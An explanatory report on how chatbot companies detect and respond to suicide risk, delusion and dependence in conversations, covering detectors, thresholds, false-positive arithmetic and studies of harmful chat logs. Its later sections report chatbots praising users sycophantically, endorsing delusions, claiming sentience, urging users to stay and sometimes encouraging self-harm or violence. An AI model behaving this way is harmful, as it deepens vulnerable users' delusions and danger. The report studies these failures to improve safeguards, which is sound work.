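# Automatic interventions in risky companion chatbot conversations: triggers, responses and the evidence for them

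## How an automatic intervention in a chat works

An automatic intervention is an action that a chatbot company's software takes when it detects a sign that a user may be in danger. It can range from a more careful reply to a text message to the user's mother. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after several people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, describes one such system. Its layers of protection include trained responses, blocked replies and helpline numbers.

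A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is designed to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with its user over many sessions. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, serves many purposes, and some people also use it for emotional support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a survey that year found that one in ten US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and one in 25 for companionship.

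Companion and general-purpose chatbots are marketed more distinctly than they are used. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some used ChatGPT as a confidant. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) calls the distinction meaningless for policy, since the risks come from technology and design features that both kinds share. The distinction probably still matters a little for interventions, because a locked chat is a nuisance to someone drafting a letter but may be more serious for someone who regards the chatbot as a partner.

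### Four risky dynamics

A risky dynamic is a pattern in a conversation that is linked to possible harm. It can come from the user, the chatbot or both. Four such dynamics give companies reason to intervene.

The clearest trigger is explicit suicidal disclosure, in which the user writes that they are thinking about suicide, planning it or preparing for it. The disclosure alone does not establish how much danger the user is in. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describe a spectrum that runs from a passive wish to be dead through active thoughts, planning and intent to an attempt. People move along it in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation.

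Risk can also build over many turns (single messages from either side) without being evident in any one of them. In *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test of suicide-risk detection on Chinese group chats, models recognised conversations about suicide attempts poorly until they had most of the conversation to read. The chatbot's replies can also get worse during a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) sorted 810 simulated conversations by how concerning the chatbot's replies became over time. The problems grew gradually in some conversations, appeared early and persisted in others, rose and then subsided in others, and hardly appeared in the rest. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

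In reinforced delusion, the user states a false belief and the chatbot agrees with it or elaborates on it. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive all day and night. A chatbot that treats this as play, or explores it with friendly curiosity, may strengthen the belief. The suspected cause is usually sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true or useful.

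Dependence or overuse is the hardest of the four to identify. The user relies on the chatbot so heavily that sleep, work or other relationships suffer, or stays for hours. The chatbot may encourage this. The warning signs in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), include replies that ask the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake and replies that present the chatbot as better than human company. Hours are easy to count, but a user may spend four hours in a chat because they are lonely or because they have a thesis due.

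### From signal to response

An automatic intervention starts with a detector. This is often a classifier, which Anthropic describes as a small AI model that scans active conversations, and it outputs a score or a label. The detector may look at one message, a whole conversation, several sessions or everything in an account. Looking at more material catches more, but it also means the company keeps more of what people have confided. OpenAI tries to limit this. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes on earlier warning signs, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious safety concern arises.

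Most detectors for suicide risk analyse what the user writes. Akpinar and colleagues instead check the chatbot's replies for eight behaviours, such as claiming emotions or promising unconditional agreement. They argue that harm depends on the user's circumstances, which the company cannot see, whereas it can see and control the replies. A detection therefore does not show that anyone has been harmed. One affectionate line in a harmless chat will trigger the detector, so they propose counting detections over time. Such detections seem a good reason to correct the chatbot, but not enough on their own to justify restricting the user.

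The system then checks the signal against a threshold, the score or rule it must meet before the system acts. A signal that sets off an intervention is called its trigger. Setting the threshold means choosing which mistakes to tolerate. Akpinar and colleagues set the threshold of an inexpensive first-stage model as high as they could while still catching at least 90% of the cases that a human annotator had labelled. They sent only the hits to a larger model, and the system reports a behaviour only when both models find it.

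A threshold can also be a written rule. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), any crisis signal puts an exchange in the top tier of severity, regardless of the other indicators. A second rule is then triggered if the reply doesn't include a recognised resource such as 988, the US suicide and crisis line. Vague advice to call a crisis line is not enough. Anyone can read such a rule and check whether the system followed it, but a model or person still has to decide what counts as a crisis signal, which is much of the difficulty.

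*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the health company Sword Health that combines these steps. A small classifier reads each new message with all the earlier turns. If it finds possible risk, a slower reasoning model checks for false alarms caused by metaphor, exaggeration, or accounts of past events with no sign of present danger. If the second model confirms the risk, the software gives the chatbot extra guidance for its next reply. On synthetic conversations, the system caught 92% of the risky conversations but only 57% of the individual risky messages, partly because the psychologists who labelled them disagreed about where risk began.

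A reviewer may then read the conversation, or a relative may get a message. Often nobody follows up, and the response on the screen is the whole intervention.

### One evening, invented

In this invented example, Nora opens a companion chatbot app at nine in the evening after a bad shift. A detector scores each message from 0 to 1, and the company has set the threshold for a helpline banner at 0.7.

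A user complains about her manager for an hour, and the scores stay near zero. At 10:05 she writes that she could go to sleep and not wake up for a year. On its own, this message scores 0.3, because tired people often write such things. Two earlier messages, in which she called herself a burden on her flatmates, raise the score to 0.55, which is still below the threshold, so no banner appears. A system with a second, lower threshold might change the chatbot's reply to ask what she means.

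At 10:40 Nora writes that she has been thinking about killing herself. The score jumps to 0.96 and a second model confirms the risk. The chatbot's next reply acknowledges what she has written, asks whether she is in danger now and gives a helpline number, which also appears in a banner. The coding rules in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) would count the helpline number as a referral, as they do any pointer to a person or service outside the chat, even a passing one. They would count the question about current danger separately.

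The user refuses to call a helpline, writing that she rang one once and will not do it again. Her refusal is hard to interpret. Some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary stay in a psychiatric ward, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, so her refusal may reflect a past experience and be weak evidence of her current state.

What happens next depends on choices the company has already made. The chatbot can repeat the helpline number, which may drive Nora away, or keep talking and ask whether she has a friend she could call. If she discloses more at eleven, she may not see a new banner. The one described in Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, for instance, does not reappear for about two hours. If the company employs reviewers, the conversation may be added to their queue. If Nora has named her sister as a contact, the company may contact her sister. Without reviewers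 or a contact, the system can only continue the conversation. The company does not find out what happens after Nora signs off at 11:20.

### Ten responses, from least to most intrusive

The order reflects how much each response takes out of the user's hands or exposes to other people. Some neighbours could reasonably swap places.

1. Changed reply. The software gives the model extra guidance, or blocks an unsafe answer, so that the user receives a more careful one. The conversation carries on and the user may notice nothing.
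2. Crisis referral. A message or banner directs the user to a helpline, an emergency service or other human help. The user decides whether to act on it.
3. AI disclosure. A notice tells the user that the chatbot is not a human. It can run on a timer, which requires no judgement about the user, or respond to signs of confusion.
4. Break prompt. After a long stretch of use, a notice suggests stopping for a while, and the user can ignore it. The State of California's *SB 243* (2025) requires such a reminder at least every three hours for users whom a companion chatbot's operator knows to be minors.
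5. Model handoff. A router switches a single reply, or the whole conversation, to a different model that the company judges safer for it. In OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company announced such a switch for signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had picked.
6. Cooldown. The app locks the chat for a fixed period. During that time the user cannot continue, even to ask for help.
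7. Ending the chat. The model or the app closes the conversation, and the user must start a new one to go on. Anthropic built a version of this to protect its models' possible welfare and, as reported in ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude's Well-Being*, regards it as an extreme measure for rare cases.
8. Human review. The software sends flagged content to a trained person, who reads it and decides what happens next. That person can catch the software's mistakes, but is also a stranger reading something the user may have told nobody else.
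9. Contact alert. The company tells a parent, or a person the user has chosen, that the user may be at risk. Under OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user first learns that an alert may go out, reviewers then examine the case, and the contact receives the general reason without any transcript.
10. Emergency dispatch. Someone sends police, an ambulance or a crisis team to the person, with or without consent. Crisis lines sometimes do this, while Saltz and Leibowicz, writing in early 2026, knew of no chatbot company that referred self-harm cases to the police.

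The ranking orders responses by how intrusive they are, not how dangerous. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation during a crisis may harm the user, so a cooldown at 10:40 could be worse for Nora than a reviewer.

### Wrong flags and missed cases

If Nora's remark at 10:05 expressed only tiredness, a banner would have been a false positive, an intervention for someone who does not have the risk it targets. If she was already suicidal, the missing banner was a false negative, a failure to intervene for someone at risk.

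Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging generally raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. A reviewer with a full queue needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. This value depends on both the detector and how common true cases are among the people it scans.

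All of these measures depend on what counts as a true case, which varies with the response. Anthropic intends its detector to flag users who may be at risk, but also fiction centred on suicide and users who want advice on helping somebody else. Flagging the last two is correct when the response is a helpline banner, but would be a false positive if it triggered an alert to someone the user knows. Anthropic says it would rather offer support that someone does not need than miss someone who does, which is reasonable for a banner the user can dismiss but not for a message to the user's family.

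### Four questions for any pairing

A trigger may justify one response and not another, so the two have to be evaluated together. The evaluation should also check whether the trigger measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a timer measures hours, and a company that calls those hours "dependence" is making an assumption that needs its own evidence.

Evidence that a response helps people has to come from what they do afterwards, or at least from how they fare compared with people who got something else. Counting the banners shown is not enough, because a person can see a banner and refuse it, as Nora did.

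How much a wrong flag harms someone depends on the response. A novelist who is wrongly flagged can close a banner in a second, but an unwanted police visit is more serious and may also lead the person to disclose less next time.

Two relevant questions are whether a less intrusive option was available and whether the user knew what might happen. Nora may accept software scanning her messages but not a reviewer reading them, or accept the reviewer but not a call to her sister. A warning when she sets up her account lets her decide what, if anything, to confide in the app, while a warning at 10:40 that someone may contact her sister lets her call her sister first.

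## Why rare crises produce many false alarms

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends heavily on how many of the users it screens are at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of how many are. It estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so adding the three shares would count them more than once.

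Even these small shares of ChatGPT's users amount to many people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the weekly totals at 1.2 million people for suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 for psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has since grown, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. At the same rates, that would mean 1.35 million and 630,000 people, but these estimates rely on the older rates because OpenAI does not seem to have published newer ones.

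### How firm the estimates are

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and then estimated how much of ChatGPT's real traffic matched them. It warned that these initial results might change materially, and that when events are this rare, even small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers.

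That effect can be large. Suppose OpenAI's measuring tool catches 90% of true cases and flags 0.15% of all users. If it wrongly flags 0.05% of the people who are not true cases, the real share is about 0.11%. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the real share is only about half that, or 0.06%. OpenAI did not publish error rates alongside the estimates, so outsiders can't make this correction. The estimates also leave out anyone in danger who never mentions it to ChatGPT.

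Signs of crisis are also rarer for a detector that judges single messages than for one that judges a user's whole week. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. That is a third of the corresponding share of users, even though the definition for messages is broader, presumably because people in crisis also send many messages about other things. The share of messages was 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.03% for emotional attachment.

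### From prevalence to false flags

If the 0.15% estimate is right, a million users in one week would include 1,500 true cases. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity (both assumed, to keep the arithmetic simple) would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. About 12% of the 11,335 flags would be correct.

The general formula for positive predictive value follows from the same steps:

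PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

The numerator is the share of all users who are true cases and are flagged. The denominator adds the share who are not true cases but are flagged anyway. When prevalence is very low, the second share is far larger than the first, even for a detector that correctly clears 99% of non-cases. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where a very accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

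The same detector would do worse at finding psychosis or mania. At a prevalence of 0.07%, only about 6% of its flags would be correct. If it judged single messages for suicidal content, at OpenAI's figure of 0.05%, about 4% of its flags would be correct. It would do far better on an app whose users were more often in trouble. At a prevalence of 1.5%, about 58% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI's figures describe ChatGPT, and a companion chatbot that attracts lonely people might have a higher prevalence, so a detector whose flags are mostly wrong on ChatGPT could still be useful there. A company would have to measure the prevalence among its own users.

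Timers have the same problem when a company treats long use as a sign of dependence. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenage users interact with ChatGPT for more than three hours straight. Suppose that 2% of users have such sessions and 0.15% are emotionally reliant. Even if every reliant user had long sessions, at most 7.5% of the users flagged by the timer would be reliant. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different groups of users, but it is a good reason to keep the response to a timer mild.

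### Stricter thresholds and second readers

A company can reduce false flags by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more true cases. Suppose the stricter setting has 99.9% specificity but only 60% sensitivity. False flags fall from 9,985 to about 999, and nearly half of all flags are correct, but missed cases rise from 150 to 600.

The other approach is to have a person check the flags. Suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of the true flags and clears 95% of the false ones. The reviewer would then confirm 1,215 of the 1,350 true flags and about 499 of the 9,985 false ones, so about 71% of confirmed flags would be correct. The detector misses 150 true cases and the reviewer wrongly clears another 135, so the two stages together miss 285.

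| Set-up, per million users | True cases flagged | False flags | Correct share of flags | True cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| Stricter detector alone | 900 | 999 | 47% | 600 |
| Detector, then reviewer who clears 95% of false flags | 1,215 | 499 | 71% | 285 |
| Detector, then reviewer who clears 80% of false flags | 1,215 | 1,997 | 38% | 285 |

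The 71% assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's, so that the reviewer is as accurate on conversations the detector wrongly flagged as on ordinary ones. This is probably too optimistic, because the detector's false flags are the harmless chats that look most like a crisis, such as a novelist's draft of a suicide note or a bleak joke between two people who always joke that way. A reviewer who reads the same words may make the same mistake. If the reviewer clears only 80% of these harder cases, the 71% falls to 38%. The assumption can also be too pessimistic, since the true cases that the detector catches may be the most obvious ones, and a reviewer might recognise more than 90% of them.

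The two judgments are even less likely to be independent when the second reader is another language model with similar training. A reviewer helps most when they have information the detector lacked, such as the user's answer to a question.

Accuracy of 95% is also a lot to expect of a person. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They rated the replies rather than the danger to the user, so the figures don't directly measure agreement about risk, but they suggest that trained people will often disagree about the same chat.

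With 900 million weekly users, the detector in this example would produce about 10.2 million flags a week. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 21,000 people working 40 hours a week. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the messages it must read. A company that wants human review at this scale needs either a much more specific detector or a rule for which flags to leave unread.

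These calculations also assume that the software works as intended once a case crosses the threshold, but it can fail there too. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that its testers received no parental alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts.

### When the detector reads every message

A detector that scores each message has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, the chance that it flags none of 500 harmless messages is 0.999^500, or about 0.61, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every day could send 500 messages in a couple of weeks. To keep the chance of a false alarm over those messages to 1%, the company would need a detector that wrongly flags only about one in 50,000 harmless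 messages.

False alarms also accumulate over weekly checks. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of users who are never at risk each week would flag about 41% of them at least once over a year.

Both results assume that errors are independent, but here they mostly are not. A detector that misclassifies someone's slang or horror story will tend to do so again the next day. A detector that processes the whole conversation with each new message gets nearly the same text each time, so it will make the same mistake several times in a row. This clustering means that fewer people ever get a false alarm, but those who do get more of them, and someone writing horror stories may see a helpline banner every evening.

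Repetition also helps the detector find real cases. If it catches a risky message only half the time, and a person in crisis sends ten of them, it has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one, again assuming that the results for each message are independent. This is one reason why the Sword Health system did much better on whole conversations than on single messages. Companies can require two or three signals before a serious response, which removes isolated false alarms more effectively than repeated ones. The resulting delay is acceptable when the signs are of growing dependence, but much harder to defend when someone has just written that they intend to die tonight.

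### How sure a company should be before it acts

A flag that is correct 12% of the time may still be worth acting on, depending on the action. Let p be the probability that the user really is at the risk in question. Let B be the net benefit of acting when the user is at risk, compared with doing nothing, and let C be the harm of acting when the user is not. Acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the first exceeds the second:

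p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C ÷ (C + B)

Some illustrative values show how far the threshold can move. If showing a helpline banner needlessly does 1 unit of harm and showing it to someone at risk does 50 units of good, the company should show it whenever the probability of risk exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If sending police to someone who is in no danger does 50 units of harm and reaching someone who is in danger does 100 units of good, the probability must exceed 50/150, or about 33%. With these values, the detector's 12% would justify showing a banner but not sending police. A reviewer's confirmation, at 71%, would justify sending police. Confirmation by the less independent reviewer, at 38%, would be only just above the threshold.

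Nobody has measured these values, and the result is sensitive to them. If a banner helps people at risk much less than assumed, so that B is 5 instead of 50, the threshold rises to 17% and the unreviewed flag no longer justifies even a banner. If an unwanted police visit does harm of 200, the threshold for a dispatch is 67%. If a response makes things worse for people at risk, B is negative and no degree of certainty justifies it. Evidence that a response works therefore matters as much as the detector's accuracy.

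The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but a company usually has other options. If the chatbot could ask the user whether they are safe, then B for a dispatch should count only what the dispatch adds beyond asking. A dispatch may add a lot when the person has stopped answering, but very little when they are still willing to talk.

Comparing the 12% with the threshold can also mislead, because 12% is an average over everyone the detector flags. It includes people who have written something unmistakable, so the probability for someone who barely passed the detector's cutoff could be only 1% or 2%. The company should apply the formula to each case, or at least to each band of scores, and it needs accurate probabilities to do that. A detector's output of 0.7, like the banner threshold in the invented example of Nora's evening, shouldn't be read as a 70% probability unless someone has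 checked that about 70% of cases with that score are real.

In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) make a related argument that clinical tools should estimate probabilities and let the clinical context determine the threshold, rather than sort people into high and low risk. They also object to judging a model by its positive predictive value. This seems right but incomplete. A low predictive value is no reason to withhold an easy, harmless offer of help, but it is still a strong reason not to send the police.

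### Expressed thoughts and future attempts

When Nora writes that she has been thinking about killing herself, a detector that flags the message is correct, whatever she does afterwards. Two people can check the flag by reading the message and comparing their verdicts. But the message does not establish whether she will attempt suicide in the coming month. The percentages calculated above all concern expressed planning or intent, so a 71% chance that a flag is correct does not mean a 71% chance of an attempt.

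Suicidal thoughts can be far more common than deaths by suicide. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* followed referrals to an adult psychiatry service. Staff recorded suicidal thoughts in 474 of the 1,000 patients on whom they collected data. Of all 3,045 people the service assessed in that period, two died by suicide during the episode of care. If suicidal thoughts were equally common among the rest, about 1,440 people had them. Even if both people who died were in that group, that is about one death per 720 people with suicidal thoughts. Two deaths are too few for a precise rate, and the count leaves out attempts that people survived. It also leaves out distress, which is reason enough to offer help.

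Researchers have tried for years to improve predictions by combining many pieces of information. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review by Belsher and colleagues, covered 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models had good overall accuracy, at 0.80 or above. But when a model predicted that a patient would die by suicide, the prediction was correct 1% of the time or less in most cases. Both results are possible because suicide deaths are so rare that even a good ranking of patients puts mostly survivors at the top.

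*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes one of the stronger models, which used health records to score visits to mental health specialists. The top 5% of visits accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths, so more than half of the attempts followed visits with lower scores. Of the patients in that top group, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. For every 10,000 of these patients, about 540 made an attempt, and an alarm would have been false for the other 9,460.

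Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and concluded that the newer algorithms were no better than the older questionnaires. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, the algorithms identified only about 45% of those who later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm. Positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

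Some published figures are much better. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, another review, found an average positive predictive value of 41% across 46 articles, with a range from 2% to 100%. The average is higher partly because the review included predictions of suicidal thoughts, which are far more common than deaths. Spittal and colleagues point to another cause, the case-control study, in which researchers select people who attempted suicide and compare them with people who did not. Selecting equal numbers of each sets the prevalence at 50%. In one Turkish study in their review, 45% of the 218 participants had attempted suicide, and the model's positive predictive value was 83.5%. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where 1% attempt suicide, it would be about 6%. A chatbot company's figure for its detector will be inflated in the same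 way if half the conversations in the test set involve a crisis, so readers need to know that proportion to interpret the figure.

Prediction is harder over short periods, and a chatbot company deciding whether to send help tonight has to predict what will happen within hours. Spittal and colleagues note that 6.5% of people discharged from a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% within four weeks. An algorithm twice as discriminating as those in the review would be right about roughly 58% of the people it flagged over the year, and 30% over the four weeks.

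Having experienced people assess the risk does not solve the problem either. In *Prediction of suicide attempts*, a study of 1,818 patients, clinicians' assessments were little better than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that everyone who attempts suicide is rated at higher risk than everyone who doesn't, they scored 0.67 for the following month and 0.60 for six months. A reviewer at a chatbot company has less information than a clinician who has met the patient.

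These studies rely mainly on health records, insurance claims and registries. A live conversation might be more informative, because people sometimes say what they plan to do and when. It could plausibly improve predictions for the next few hours, but to show this, researchers would have to find out what later happened to users.

### What clinicians do with risk scores

Clinical guidance now largely advises against using such scores to allocate care. NICE (2022), the body that issues health guidance in England, told clinicians not to use risk tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. According to the University of Manchester's summary in *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, assessment should focus instead on what the person needs and how to keep them safe. The university's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools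 should not be used* describes one of the studies behind this position, which found that most scales did no better after self-harm than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse.

A positive predictive value under 5% means that more than 95% of a tool's predictions of suicide are wrong. A *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) gives this figure for the tools but overstates the case by concluding that they are wrong more than 95% of the time. Their predictions of survival are nearly always right, although predicting survival for everyone would also nearly always be right.

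Spittal and colleagues also report a serious counterargument from a simulation study. It found that following patients up with active contact could be cost-effective if the test used to select them had a sensitivity of just 17% at 95% specificity. For cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, the required sensitivity was 36%. Some existing models meet both conditions. As with the action threshold, a poor test can still direct help usefully if the help is cheap enough and works well enough. Spittal and colleagues reply that most people who go on to harm themselves score below the cut-off and would miss out on help that could have benefited them.

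That objection only partly applies to chatbots. A company can show a helpline to everyone who mentions suicide at almost no extra cost per person, so it does not need to predict who will make an attempt. But human reviewers are scarce, and a company that sends them only the highest-scoring conversations is rationing help by risk score, which NICE advises against. It may have no alternative at this scale, but it should not treat a low score as evidence that someone is safe, or let the chatbot respond less carefully to a person who has disclosed suicidal thoughts because their score is low.

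## Warning signs in recorded conversations

Transcripts of conversations that went badly are an obvious place to find signals a detector could use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on such transcripts from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or from their relatives. Participants came through a survey, referrals from journalists, and the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people who report emotional harm from AI.

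The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. One user began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics and came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

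The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, each labelling one behaviour by the user or the chatbot. They then used a language model to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, but the codes about harm and a few others required at least 9. In a sample the researchers checked, human raters confirmed about two thirds of the matches. Moore and colleagues therefore recommend the tool for broad statistics or for choosing messages for a person to read, and do not offer it as a way to tell delusional chats from others.

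### Common behaviours and long conversations

The chatbots praised or encouraged the user in about 65% of their messages, attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in about 37%, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21%. Users expressed delusional beliefs in about 15% of their own messages.

These shares do not show which behaviours would make good triggers, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of unharmed users. Praise, for example, could be nearly as common in chats about everyday tasks such as writing cover letters.

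Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, and about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Their definitions differ from the 28 codes, so the two studies can't be combined to calculate an error rate. In the Claude conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, so a company that waits for complaints will miss many of these cases.

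After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was over 50% longer. These results don't establish that such messages keep people talking, because the analysis compared messages at the same relative position in conversations of different lengths. The halfway point leaves 500 messages in a 1,000-message chat but only five in a ten-message chat. The result would look the same if romantic messages were more common in long chats, perhaps because attached users both talk for longer and invite affection.

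### Replies to suicidal and violent statements

Two researchers read every user message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed the label for 69 of the 81 messages marked suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked violent. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings after 66% of the suicidal messages and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. After violent messages, they discouraged violence only 17% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33%.

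These percentages describe very few people, since only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages and only two sent that many violent ones. The researchers checked only a sample of the labels on the chatbots' replies by hand. Human raters agreed with three of ten labels for facilitating self-harm and three of ten for facilitating violence, so the true rates of encouragement may be much lower.

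The finding that chatbots fail to discourage self-harm is better supported, since raters agreed with seven of the ten labels for that behaviour and the model missed no cases in the sample. If chatbots neither discourage self-harm nor refer the user to help after four in ten suicidal messages, a separate system that shows a helpline could help. It may not be enough, because many participants were in crisis repeatedly, which Moore and colleagues take as a sign that phone numbers don't work for everyone.

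### How a delusion persists

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's logs to examine whether the user or the chatbot keeps a delusion going. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each endorsement raised the odds of another and how quickly that effect faded.

A user's delusional message had the largest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved before the chatbot's next turn ended. The chatbot's own delusional messages affected its later messages for longer, with a half-life of about 2.5 turns. These effects accumulate when delusional messages come close together. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. The other effects, including the chatbot's effect on the user, raised the odds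 by a quarter to a half.

If this is right, a system should check whether the chatbot has already endorsed the delusion, as well as what the user has just written. When the system hands the conversation to a safer model, the full transcript will include the replies that sustained the delusion, so it may help to remove or summarise them first.

The study shows only that some messages tend to precede others. A user's worsening illness could influence both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Mehta and colleagues did not examine what happens after a chatbot disagrees, and they warn against using their labels for clinical triage or automated enforcement.

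### Replaying real conversations to other models

These logs come mostly from GPT-4o, so they provide little evidence about other models. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test from the logs of 18 of the participants and ran it on 16 models available by spring 2026.

The researchers cut the conversations into excerpts of up to 20 messages and kept 589 that clearly showed at least one behaviour of interest. The tested model writes a reply to each user turn in an excerpt. Each time, it receives the original conversation up to and including that turn, with the original chatbot's earlier replies rather than its own. Another model judges each reply for one of 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest and discouraging self-harm.

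Every model responds to the same real messages, which makes the comparison fair. However, the tested model's replies never become part of the conversation, so a good early reply can't improve the rest of it. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour, in excerpts chosen because the original chatbot had shown it.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Facilitates self-harm | Discourages self-harm |
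|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 3.0 | 25.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 7.0 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 7.0 | 28.0 |

GPT-5.4 did best overall, while Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed delusions in about 60% of replies. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed a delusion but also rarely discouraged self-harm, so a company can't infer one behaviour from the other. The self-harm scores may be a little harsh because the judge scores every reply, so a model that discourages self-harm once and then listens for three turns gets no credit for those three.

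The gap between the newer models and the original chatbots exaggerates the progress. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the excerpts, it endorsed delusions in 37% of replies, down from 85% originally. They had deliberately picked bad excerpts, so even the same model would tend to do better on a second run. The original product may also have had instructions or memory of other chats that the test lacked.

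When 350 earlier messages were added, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Concerning replies also became more common as conversations got longer in the simulations in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. Conversation length could therefore be a useful trigger for checking the chatbot more closely, even if it is a poor measure of the user's dependence.

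The test also suggests that a company's largest model may not be the safest one for a handoff. In one excerpt, a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 replied that the user had succeeded, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense.

### Eight behaviours and a two-stage detector

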